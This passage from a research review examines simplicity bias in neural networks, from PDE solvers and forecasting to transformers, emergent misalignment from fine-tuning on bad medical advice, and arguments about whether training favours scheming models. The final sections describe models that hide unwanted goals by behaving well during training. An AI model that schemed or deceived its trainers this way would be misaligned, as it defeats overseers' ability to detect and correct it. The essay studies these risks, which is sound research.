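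Spectral bias explains only some of this error. For the Korteweg–de Vries and Burgers equations, which describe waves, the branch network made larger errors on patterns whose amounts changed faster with the starting condition, meaning they had higher frequencies. For the advection-diffusion equation, which describes how a substance drifts and spreads, the frequencies hardly differed between patterns, yet the network overfitted all of them about equally. Heinlein and Taraz suggest that this problem has so few patterns that the network can memorize the training cases, but they haven't tested this. Their frequency estimates are also rough, and they use them only to compare patterns within one problem.

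The strength of each pattern also matters. The training gradient is the sum of the patterns' gradients, each multiplied by the square of the pattern's strength, so a pattern with a tenth of the strength has a hundredth of the weight. Plain gradient descent improved only the ten or so strongest patterns, and most of the remaining error came from patterns of intermediate strength. Adam improved about 30. With all patterns weighted equally, gradient descent learned the weak ones in training but overfitted them badly. A compromise between equal and ordinary weights gave the lowest test error. As with Fourier features, the default preference for the dominant part of the signal was too strong, but removing it entirely did harm.

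### Forecasting

In time-series forecasting, a model that fits high frequencies well isn't necessarily better. In *FreLE*, Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of ten models on a standard data set from electricity transformers, separately for the lowest 10% of frequencies, the next 40% and the highest 50%. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Low-frequency error | Middle | High | Squared error of the forecast |
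|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.272 |
| TiDE | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.289 |
| TimesNet | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.320 |
| FreTS | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.51 | 0.351 |

Sun and colleagues report strict spectral bias in every model except TimesNet, but in their figures FreTS is also an exception, fitting the middle frequencies better than the low ones. TimesNet fitted high frequencies far better than the other models, yet FITS and TiDE made better forecasts. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

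These errors were also measured at the end of training, so they don't show what the models learned first. Fast variation in such data is often noise, which no model can predict, and this alone would produce larger errors at high frequencies. Some of the models have no activation function, so activation functions can't be the only cause.

Using a wave-like activation function reduced spectral bias in some synthetic tests but had almost no effect on more complicated signals. Sun and colleagues instead add a loss term that compares the Fourier transforms of the forecast and the true series. They report the best result in 38 comparisons across seven data sets, though other groups would need to confirm this.

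### When smoothness supplies the missing information

In some problems, the bias does useful work because the data alone can't determine the answer. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators*, use it to calculate correlation functions in conformal field theories, which describe systems such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. A correlation function measures how strongly fluctuations at different points are related. In the simplest case, it depends on one number z between 0 and 1 and satisfies

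G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) · G(1 − z),

where Δ is a known constant of the theory. The equation only links the value at z to the value at 1 − z, so the right half of the function follows from the left half, and the left half can be almost anything. Infinitely many functions satisfy it, and very few describe a real system.

Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks to satisfy this equation. Besides Δ, they supplied only the function's behavior near z = 0 and its value at one point. In every theory they tried, the network learned a function within a few percent of the known one. One of these theories was the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnets that nobody has solved exactly. For it, they compared the result with independent numerical calculations. By three measures of smoothness, the physical functions were among the smoothest that satisfy the constraints. Networks with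 tanh or GELU units did better than ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks.

As a check, the researchers replaced the network with a sum of polynomials and a penalty on the higher-degree ones. This also worked, but only with a suitable penalty, which they could not choose without knowing the answer. The network needed no such choice. But nobody has proved that physical correlation functions must be the smoothest candidates. If one were not, the training loss would not reveal the error, because a wrong function can satisfy the equation equally well.

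### Larger networks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The networks used for this have usually been small, because larger ones often did worse. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) propose in *SimBa* that these networks lack the simplicity bias that protects large image and language models from overfitting. Their design rescales observations using a running mean and variance, and adds residual connections and layer normalization.

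The SimBa researchers measured simplicity as *Neural Redshift* had, by the average frequency of the functions a network computes with random weights. SimBa, a design that includes residual connections and layer normalization, produced functions with lower average frequency than a plain network did. When the researchers increased the number of weights from 0.1 million to 17 million on tasks in which a simulated humanoid learns to move, the plain network got worse and SimBa kept improving. On a group of hard tasks with humanoids and dogs, residual connections alone raised the average reward by 50 points over the plain network, layer normalization alone by 150, and the full design by 550. Across 51 control tasks, SimBa matched or beat the best existing methods of its kind.

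These results don't isolate simplicity as the cause. The study compared only a few designs, and layer normalization and rescaled observations also keep training stable as the data change while an agent learns. Some earlier studies cited by Teney and colleagues suggest instead that spectral bias can hold back reinforcement learning, and tested Fourier features or sine units as a remedy. Adding Fourier features to SimBa at several sizes would help separate the effect of simplicity from that of stable training. If the network scales because of its bias towards low frequencies, the larger versions should lose their advantage as the features shift towards high frequencies, even with the normalization in place.

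## Do transformers and language models prefer the simpler solution?

Small transformers trained on strings of bits tend to learn simple functions, meaning that flipping one input bit rarely changes their output. The evidence for large language models is weaker, and the best of it comes from fine-tuning. Models trained on one narrow kind of bad advice tend to learn a broader rule, which fits the data with smaller weight changes than the narrow rule would. Researchers disagree about whether a preference for simplicity also shapes the goals a model acquires, and no experiment has tested this directly.

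### What low sensitivity buys

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers fit random labels with less sensitive functions than LSTMs do. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites later theoretical and experimental support for this, including a 2025 study by Bhavya Vasudeva and others, and explains why low sensitivity protects a network when its inputs contain errors.

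Suppose a trained network g mislabels a share ε of clean strings, and each input bit then flips independently with probability p. The network's error on the noisy strings is at most

ε + p·I(g),

where I(g) is its sensitivity. To see why, go through the string one position at a time. Each position flips with probability p, and I(g) is the sum over positions of the chance that a flip there changes the output. The flips together therefore change the output with probability at most p·I(g).

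With ε = 0 and p = 0.1, the limit is 10% for a function that copies one bit, 15% for the majority of three bits, and 40% for the parity of four bits. The true error for the parity function is about 30%, because two flips cancel each other.

### Training on noisy inputs

This limit applies to networks that learn from clean strings and are given noisy ones later. Peters and colleagues studied the reverse case. They drew random strings, computed each string's label, and then flipped some of its bits. They trained networks on the damaged strings with the original labels to see whether the networks would learn the function that had produced the labels.

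Transformers preferred the simpler solution for some functions. In one experiment, networks had to learn the majority of five particular bits in a string of 20 or 40 from 2,000 training examples. Researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, with varied settings. Even at modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy the noise allows. On the parity of four bits out of 20, many networks of both kinds failed, but some transformers learned the function from noisy data and practically no LSTM did.

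For parity and for majority of an odd number of bits, however, the rule that best predicts the label from a noisy string is the original function itself. Flipping an even number of bits leaves parity unchanged, and an even number of flips is more likely than an odd number when p is below 0.5, so the noisy string's own parity is the best guess.

Most functions don't have this property. Suppose the label is 1 only if two particular bits are both 1, and p is 0.3. When both bits of the noisy string are 1, the chance that both were originally 1 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best guess is 0 even for these strings. The best predictor therefore always answers 0. It is wrong 25% of the time, while the true function applied to noisy strings is wrong 25.5% of the time.

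Peters and colleagues proved a general version of this for random functions of many bits. Half of all single-bit flips change the output of such a function. For the best predictor from noisy strings, their formula gives about 43% when p is 0.1, 34% when p is 0.2 and 24% when p is 0.3. The best predictor is thus less sensitive on average than the function that made the labels, although they found individual exceptions.

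They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few of ten bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, and generally got clean strings wrong. They recovered the true function only when its sensitivity and its accuracy on noisy data were close to those of the best predictor.

### The trap experiment

That result doesn't show that simplicity bias caused the failure. A network that minimizes its error on noisy data should learn the best predictor for that data whether or not it prefers simple functions. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues searched for a function that was almost as accurate on noisy strings as the best predictor but more sensitive. A network with no preference for simple functions could then learn either one.

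The function they chose depends on eight of 14 bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are ones. With p = 0.2, the rule that best predicts the output from noisy strings also outputs 1 when there are two ones. By the paper's definitions, both rules are right about 62% of the time on noisy strings, within half a percentage point of each other, but the true function has a sensitivity of 3.5 and the best predictor about 2.6.

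The transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs failed too, but by memorizing the noisy training examples. The researchers then added −λI(g), a term that rewards sensitive functions, to the transformers' loss, and for a narrow range of λ the transformers learned the true function. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity.) Since the data and the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the preference for low sensitivity had kept the transformers from learning the true function.

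The method doesn't help when the simpler rule is much more accurate on noisy data. When the target was the majority of four bits out of 30, with ties counted as 1 and p = 0.32, transformers typically failed to learn it for many values of λ. Noise also has to be heavy to matter. In the experiments with random functions, the best noisy predictor was usually the true function when p was below about 0.1. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in text could keep language models from learning precise rules such as arithmetic, but they tested only independent flips in random bit strings. If errors in neighbouring positions tend to occur together, the best noisy predictor can be more sensitive than the true function.

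### Hard features and large data sets

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on a related task. The label was the parity of half the bits in a d-bit string, and the noise flipped some of the labels instead of the inputs. Raising d makes the feature less available, and flipping more labels makes it less predictive, so the two properties from the work on shortcuts can vary separately.

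Transformers handled wrong labels better than fully connected networks did, but handled long strings worse. With 8,000 clean examples, both learned the parity reliably up to d = 16. With ten times as many examples and the same number of training steps, the fully connected network reached d = 22, but the transformer got worse. At d = 18 and 80,000 examples, it classified only 50.6% of its training set correctly, which is no better than guessing.

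The transformer was limited by training time, not capacity. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the longest string the transformer could learn rose from 14 bits to 20 as the training set grew from 2,400 to 240,000 examples. Larger training sets still slowed learning. At d = 22, the transformer fit 90.4% of 24,000 examples but only 77.1% of 240,000, even after ten times as many steps. The description-length formula of Marty and colleagues compares fully learned rules, so it doesn't capture how more data can delay the better rule instead of favouring it.

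Sensitivity can't explain everything the transformers did. At d = 16, they learned the right parity from about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. The parity of eight bits has a sensitivity of 8, which is also the average for a random function of 16 bits. A preference for low sensitivity therefore wouldn't favor parity over a memorized table, but a preference for short descriptions would. However, transformers usually have difficulty learning parity, which fits a preference for low sensitivity better than one for short descriptions, so neither measure accounts for all the results.

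Paren also combined five easy features, each correct 60% of the time, with one longer parity that was always correct. Trained on 8,000 examples, the fully connected network and the transformer both fit about 99.9% of the training set, but in most cases they failed to use the parity once it had ten or more bits. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularization and a different learning rate.

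As with activation functions, design choices within a transformer affect how strongly it prefers simpler solutions. Models that forecast time series often group neighbouring values into patches before the first layer. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt a signal made of one slow wave and one fast wave. The version with patches of 16 values missed the fast wave, while the version that read single values could capture part of it.

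### Shortcuts in large language models

A language model may rely on a shortcut because it is the most reliable feature in the training data, or the only one, rather than because it is simple. To show a preference for simplicity, an experiment needs at least two rules that fit the training data about equally well, a measure of simplicity chosen beforehand, and a test on which the rules give different predictions. The trap experiment meets these conditions, but it uses small networks and artificial data.

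The two studies of large models described earlier are evidence of spurious correlations, but neither shows that the models chose the simpler of two adequate rules. In the betting task from *Inverse Scaling*, larger models followed the accidental rule, but nobody measured whether it was simpler for them than the intended one. The accidental patterns in *Chunky Post-Training* probably helped to predict the training replies, so any good learner would have picked them up.

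Researchers had reported that a few good examples quickly undo the harm from fine-tuning a model on bad ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced this result but found that much of the effect came from a difference in length between the two sets of responses. Once the lengths were evened out without changing the meaning, training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behavior. Length is an easy feature to detect, but the experiment doesn't compare it with a harder feature that was equally informative.

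### Bad medical advice as a test

Fine-tuning is a better test because researchers can build two solutions to the same task and compare them. In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Later studies produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

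It is puzzling that a model trained on bad medical advice learns "give bad answers" when "give bad medical answers" would also fit the data. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the AI Alignment Forum, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues tried to make a model learn only the narrow rule. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

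Adding good advice on other subjects didn't separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share was cut to a twelfth, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did most of the effect on medical questions, where the model gave bad advice in under 5% of answers.

The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty while the model trained on bad medical advice. The penalty was based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities had moved from the original model's, on matched questions about other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

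### Efficiency and stability

Soligo, Turner and colleagues built pairs of narrow and general solutions to compare, using three methods that all acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One method added a trained list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the layer's activations. The other two used small and larger versions of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a compact correction to them.

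They called a solution efficient if it reached a low loss on the bad medical advice with a small correction. To measure this, they scaled each correction up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger correction to reach their best loss, and even then the general solution's loss was lower.

The researchers tested stability by mixing random noise into the trained correction x, replacing it with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is noise at right angles to x. This keeps the total size the same while ε sets the share of noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in every setup. When they started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to the general solution, both with steering vectors and with LoRA.

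These results match two ideas described earlier, that simple functions better survive random changes to the weights and that small weights correspond to short programs. But Musat's theorem about small weights doesn't cover LoRA corrections, so we can't convert the size of a correction into a description length. The experiment shows that, by these measures, the general solution is easier to reach and hold.

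### Why would the general rule fit better?

A reader of the post could see why a broad rule would be simpler, but found it odd that it also fit the medical data better, since both rules recommend the same answers there. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and is penalized heavily when it occasionally gets this wrong.

To see how this could happen, suppose the general model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.8. The narrow model gives it 0.9 in 98% of cases, but mistakenly gives it 0.001 in the other 2%. The narrow model assigns the higher probability on average, 0.88 against 0.80, but its cross-entropy loss is also higher, 0.24 against 0.22, because each rare mistake has a loss of almost 7. The reader replied that language models recognize medical questions easily, so such mistakes should be rare. The researcher offered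 the explanation as a possibility and hadn't yet tested it.

Another commenter blamed the data. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice and had been instructed to give subtly misaligned answers. A model can reproduce such data by adopting a short instruction, and adding "only on medical questions" makes that instruction longer. On this view, almost any change of character is easier to learn when it is unconditional, whether or not it involves misalignment.

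Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. So the effect doesn't need machine-written data. But if good answers also cause some misalignment, part of the effect may come from erasing the model's earlier safety training, which would happen whether or not the rule learned in fine-tuning was simple.

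The same study varied the learning rate in several patterns while training a model on risky financial advice. No pattern made the model meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere without a worse fit to the advice, and lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. This agrees with the finding that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. However, the result covers only one model and one data set, and training with a KL penalty had already produced narrow solutions.

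### How general is the general solution?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuned models learn a rule as broad as "be evil". They took 822 user prompts that invite a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

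The format of the data mattered as much as its content. Rewriting the same material in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Earlier work had found one direction in activation space that seemed to carry misalignment in every model. Li and colleagues found that the directions were similar in models trained on medical advice and on financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

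Some of these figures probably overstate the support for the theory. The researchers report the layer with the best correlation in each case, and they averaged harm over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise. For three of the four data sets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which could by itself lead to more harmful answers. Distance also did not predict what happened when the researchers added random tokens to a prompt, although the tokens often changed the answer greatly.

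Even so, the results limit what "general" can mean. The usual test questions for misalignment are open-ended requests, much like requests for advice. In reply to a similar criticism, Soligo said the dispute is about definitions. Her group counts medicine and finance as different domains because their subjects differ, while critics see both as the same kind of conversation. The simplest rule for the model may be "give bad answers to people who ask for advice", which is broader than the training data but much narrower than a change of character.

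The measurements are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which scores for identical answers changed substantially with the judge and the threshold, and in which the usual score did not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It says the reason for the broad generalization is still contested.

### Simplicity and learned goals

Some AI safety researchers use simplicity in a more ambitious argument about what goals an advanced model would have. They worry about scheming, in which a model with unwanted goals behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. Since a schemer and a well-intentioned model behave alike in training, the training data can't distinguish them, and the outcome depends on which one the training process is biased toward.

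Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, warns that researchers understand these preferences poorly, so he considers two scenarios. If training usually produces much the same model whatever path it takes, the simplicity of the final model matters most. A well-intentioned model has to contain the goal its trainers intended, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, because it will behave well in training anyway. A preference for simplicity would then favour the schemer, but a preference for fast computation would count against it because it has to work out how to behave. If the path does matter, the outcome depends on what the model learns first.

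This argument depends on measuring a goal's simplicity by the number of bits needed to specify it inside a model that has already learned a lot about the world. If the model represents a million concepts, pointing to one takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. An intended goal that is hard to define from scratch could therefore take nearly as few bits to specify as a simple one.

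In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith raises a further doubt about the argument. A bias towards simple functions helps a model describe the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Goals don't describe anything, so there are no true goals for a simplicity bias to find. This weakens one reason to expect the bias to affect goals, but a bias built into the architecture would act on whatever the network learns, whether or not it was useful. Carlsmith also notes that some versions of the argument simply give schemers a higher prior probability, without appealing to simplicity.

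He also considers models that neither scheme nor share the intended goal. They pursue the simplest goal that earns full reward in training, much as a network classifies stars and moons by their position. Lauro Langosco and others trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. It had learned a shortcut goal, but it didn't try to hide this, and the researchers didn't measure which goal was simpler.

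### Counting goals

According to a related argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would make it well-intentioned. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new examples than fit it and succeed. Networks do generalize, so the number of solutions is a poor guide to which one training finds.

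One response is that researchers spent years developing methods that avoid overfitting, and no such methods exist yet for scheming. The evidence on generalization supports only part of this. Ordinary networks generalize even without explicit regularization, but tanh networks with large initial weights generalize much worse, so some of the success comes from people's choices.

A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, sets out the general form of the argument. If there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Belrose and Pope's example shows that we can have a strong reason to expect a Y, but not that we have one in the case of goals.

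The prior over functions from Mingard and colleagues helps show what would settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit in a model's description halves its probability. A well-intentioned model needs A bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer needs K bits for its own goal and S bits for the strategy of playing along. There are about 2^K goals of length K, each with a weight of 2^(−K−S), so the schemers at each length have a total weight of about 2^(−S), compared with 2^(−A) for the well-intentioned model.

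Schemers therefore have the advantage if S is smaller than A, and lose it if S is larger than A by more than a few bits. With the 20-bit pointer, the outcome depends on whether adding the strategy to a model that already understands its situation takes more than about 20 bits. Nobody has measured S or A. A prior that gave every goal the same probability would favour schemers because they are more numerous, but Belrose and Pope argue against assuming such a prior.

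Other measures of simplicity can give the opposite answer. If we measure the simplicity of the function from inputs to outputs, a schemer looks more complicated than a well-intentioned model, because its behavior has to change when it judges that it is safe to stop pretending. The fine-tuning results suggest that such conditions are hard to learn. But one commenter on the work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues pointed out that a single disposition can produce conditional behavior. A model that always seeks the highest score might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones without learning a separate condition for each.

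| Claim | Simplicity measure it needs | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A schemer's goal is cheaper to specify than the intended one | Bits needed to pick out a goal in a trained model | None |
| Schemers win because they are more numerous | Probability that training gives to each goal | Sampling of random weights, for functions of seven bits |
| A broad bad rule is easier to learn than a narrow one | Loss at a given size of correction, and under noise | Narrow and general fine-tuning on medical advice |

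The method in the last row could be extended to goals. Researchers could train a model on tasks where two goals earn exactly the same reward, build a version that pursues each goal, and compare the versions by loss, size of correction and resistance to noise. Repeating this with goals whose descriptions differ in length would show whether length predicts which goal training tends to produce.
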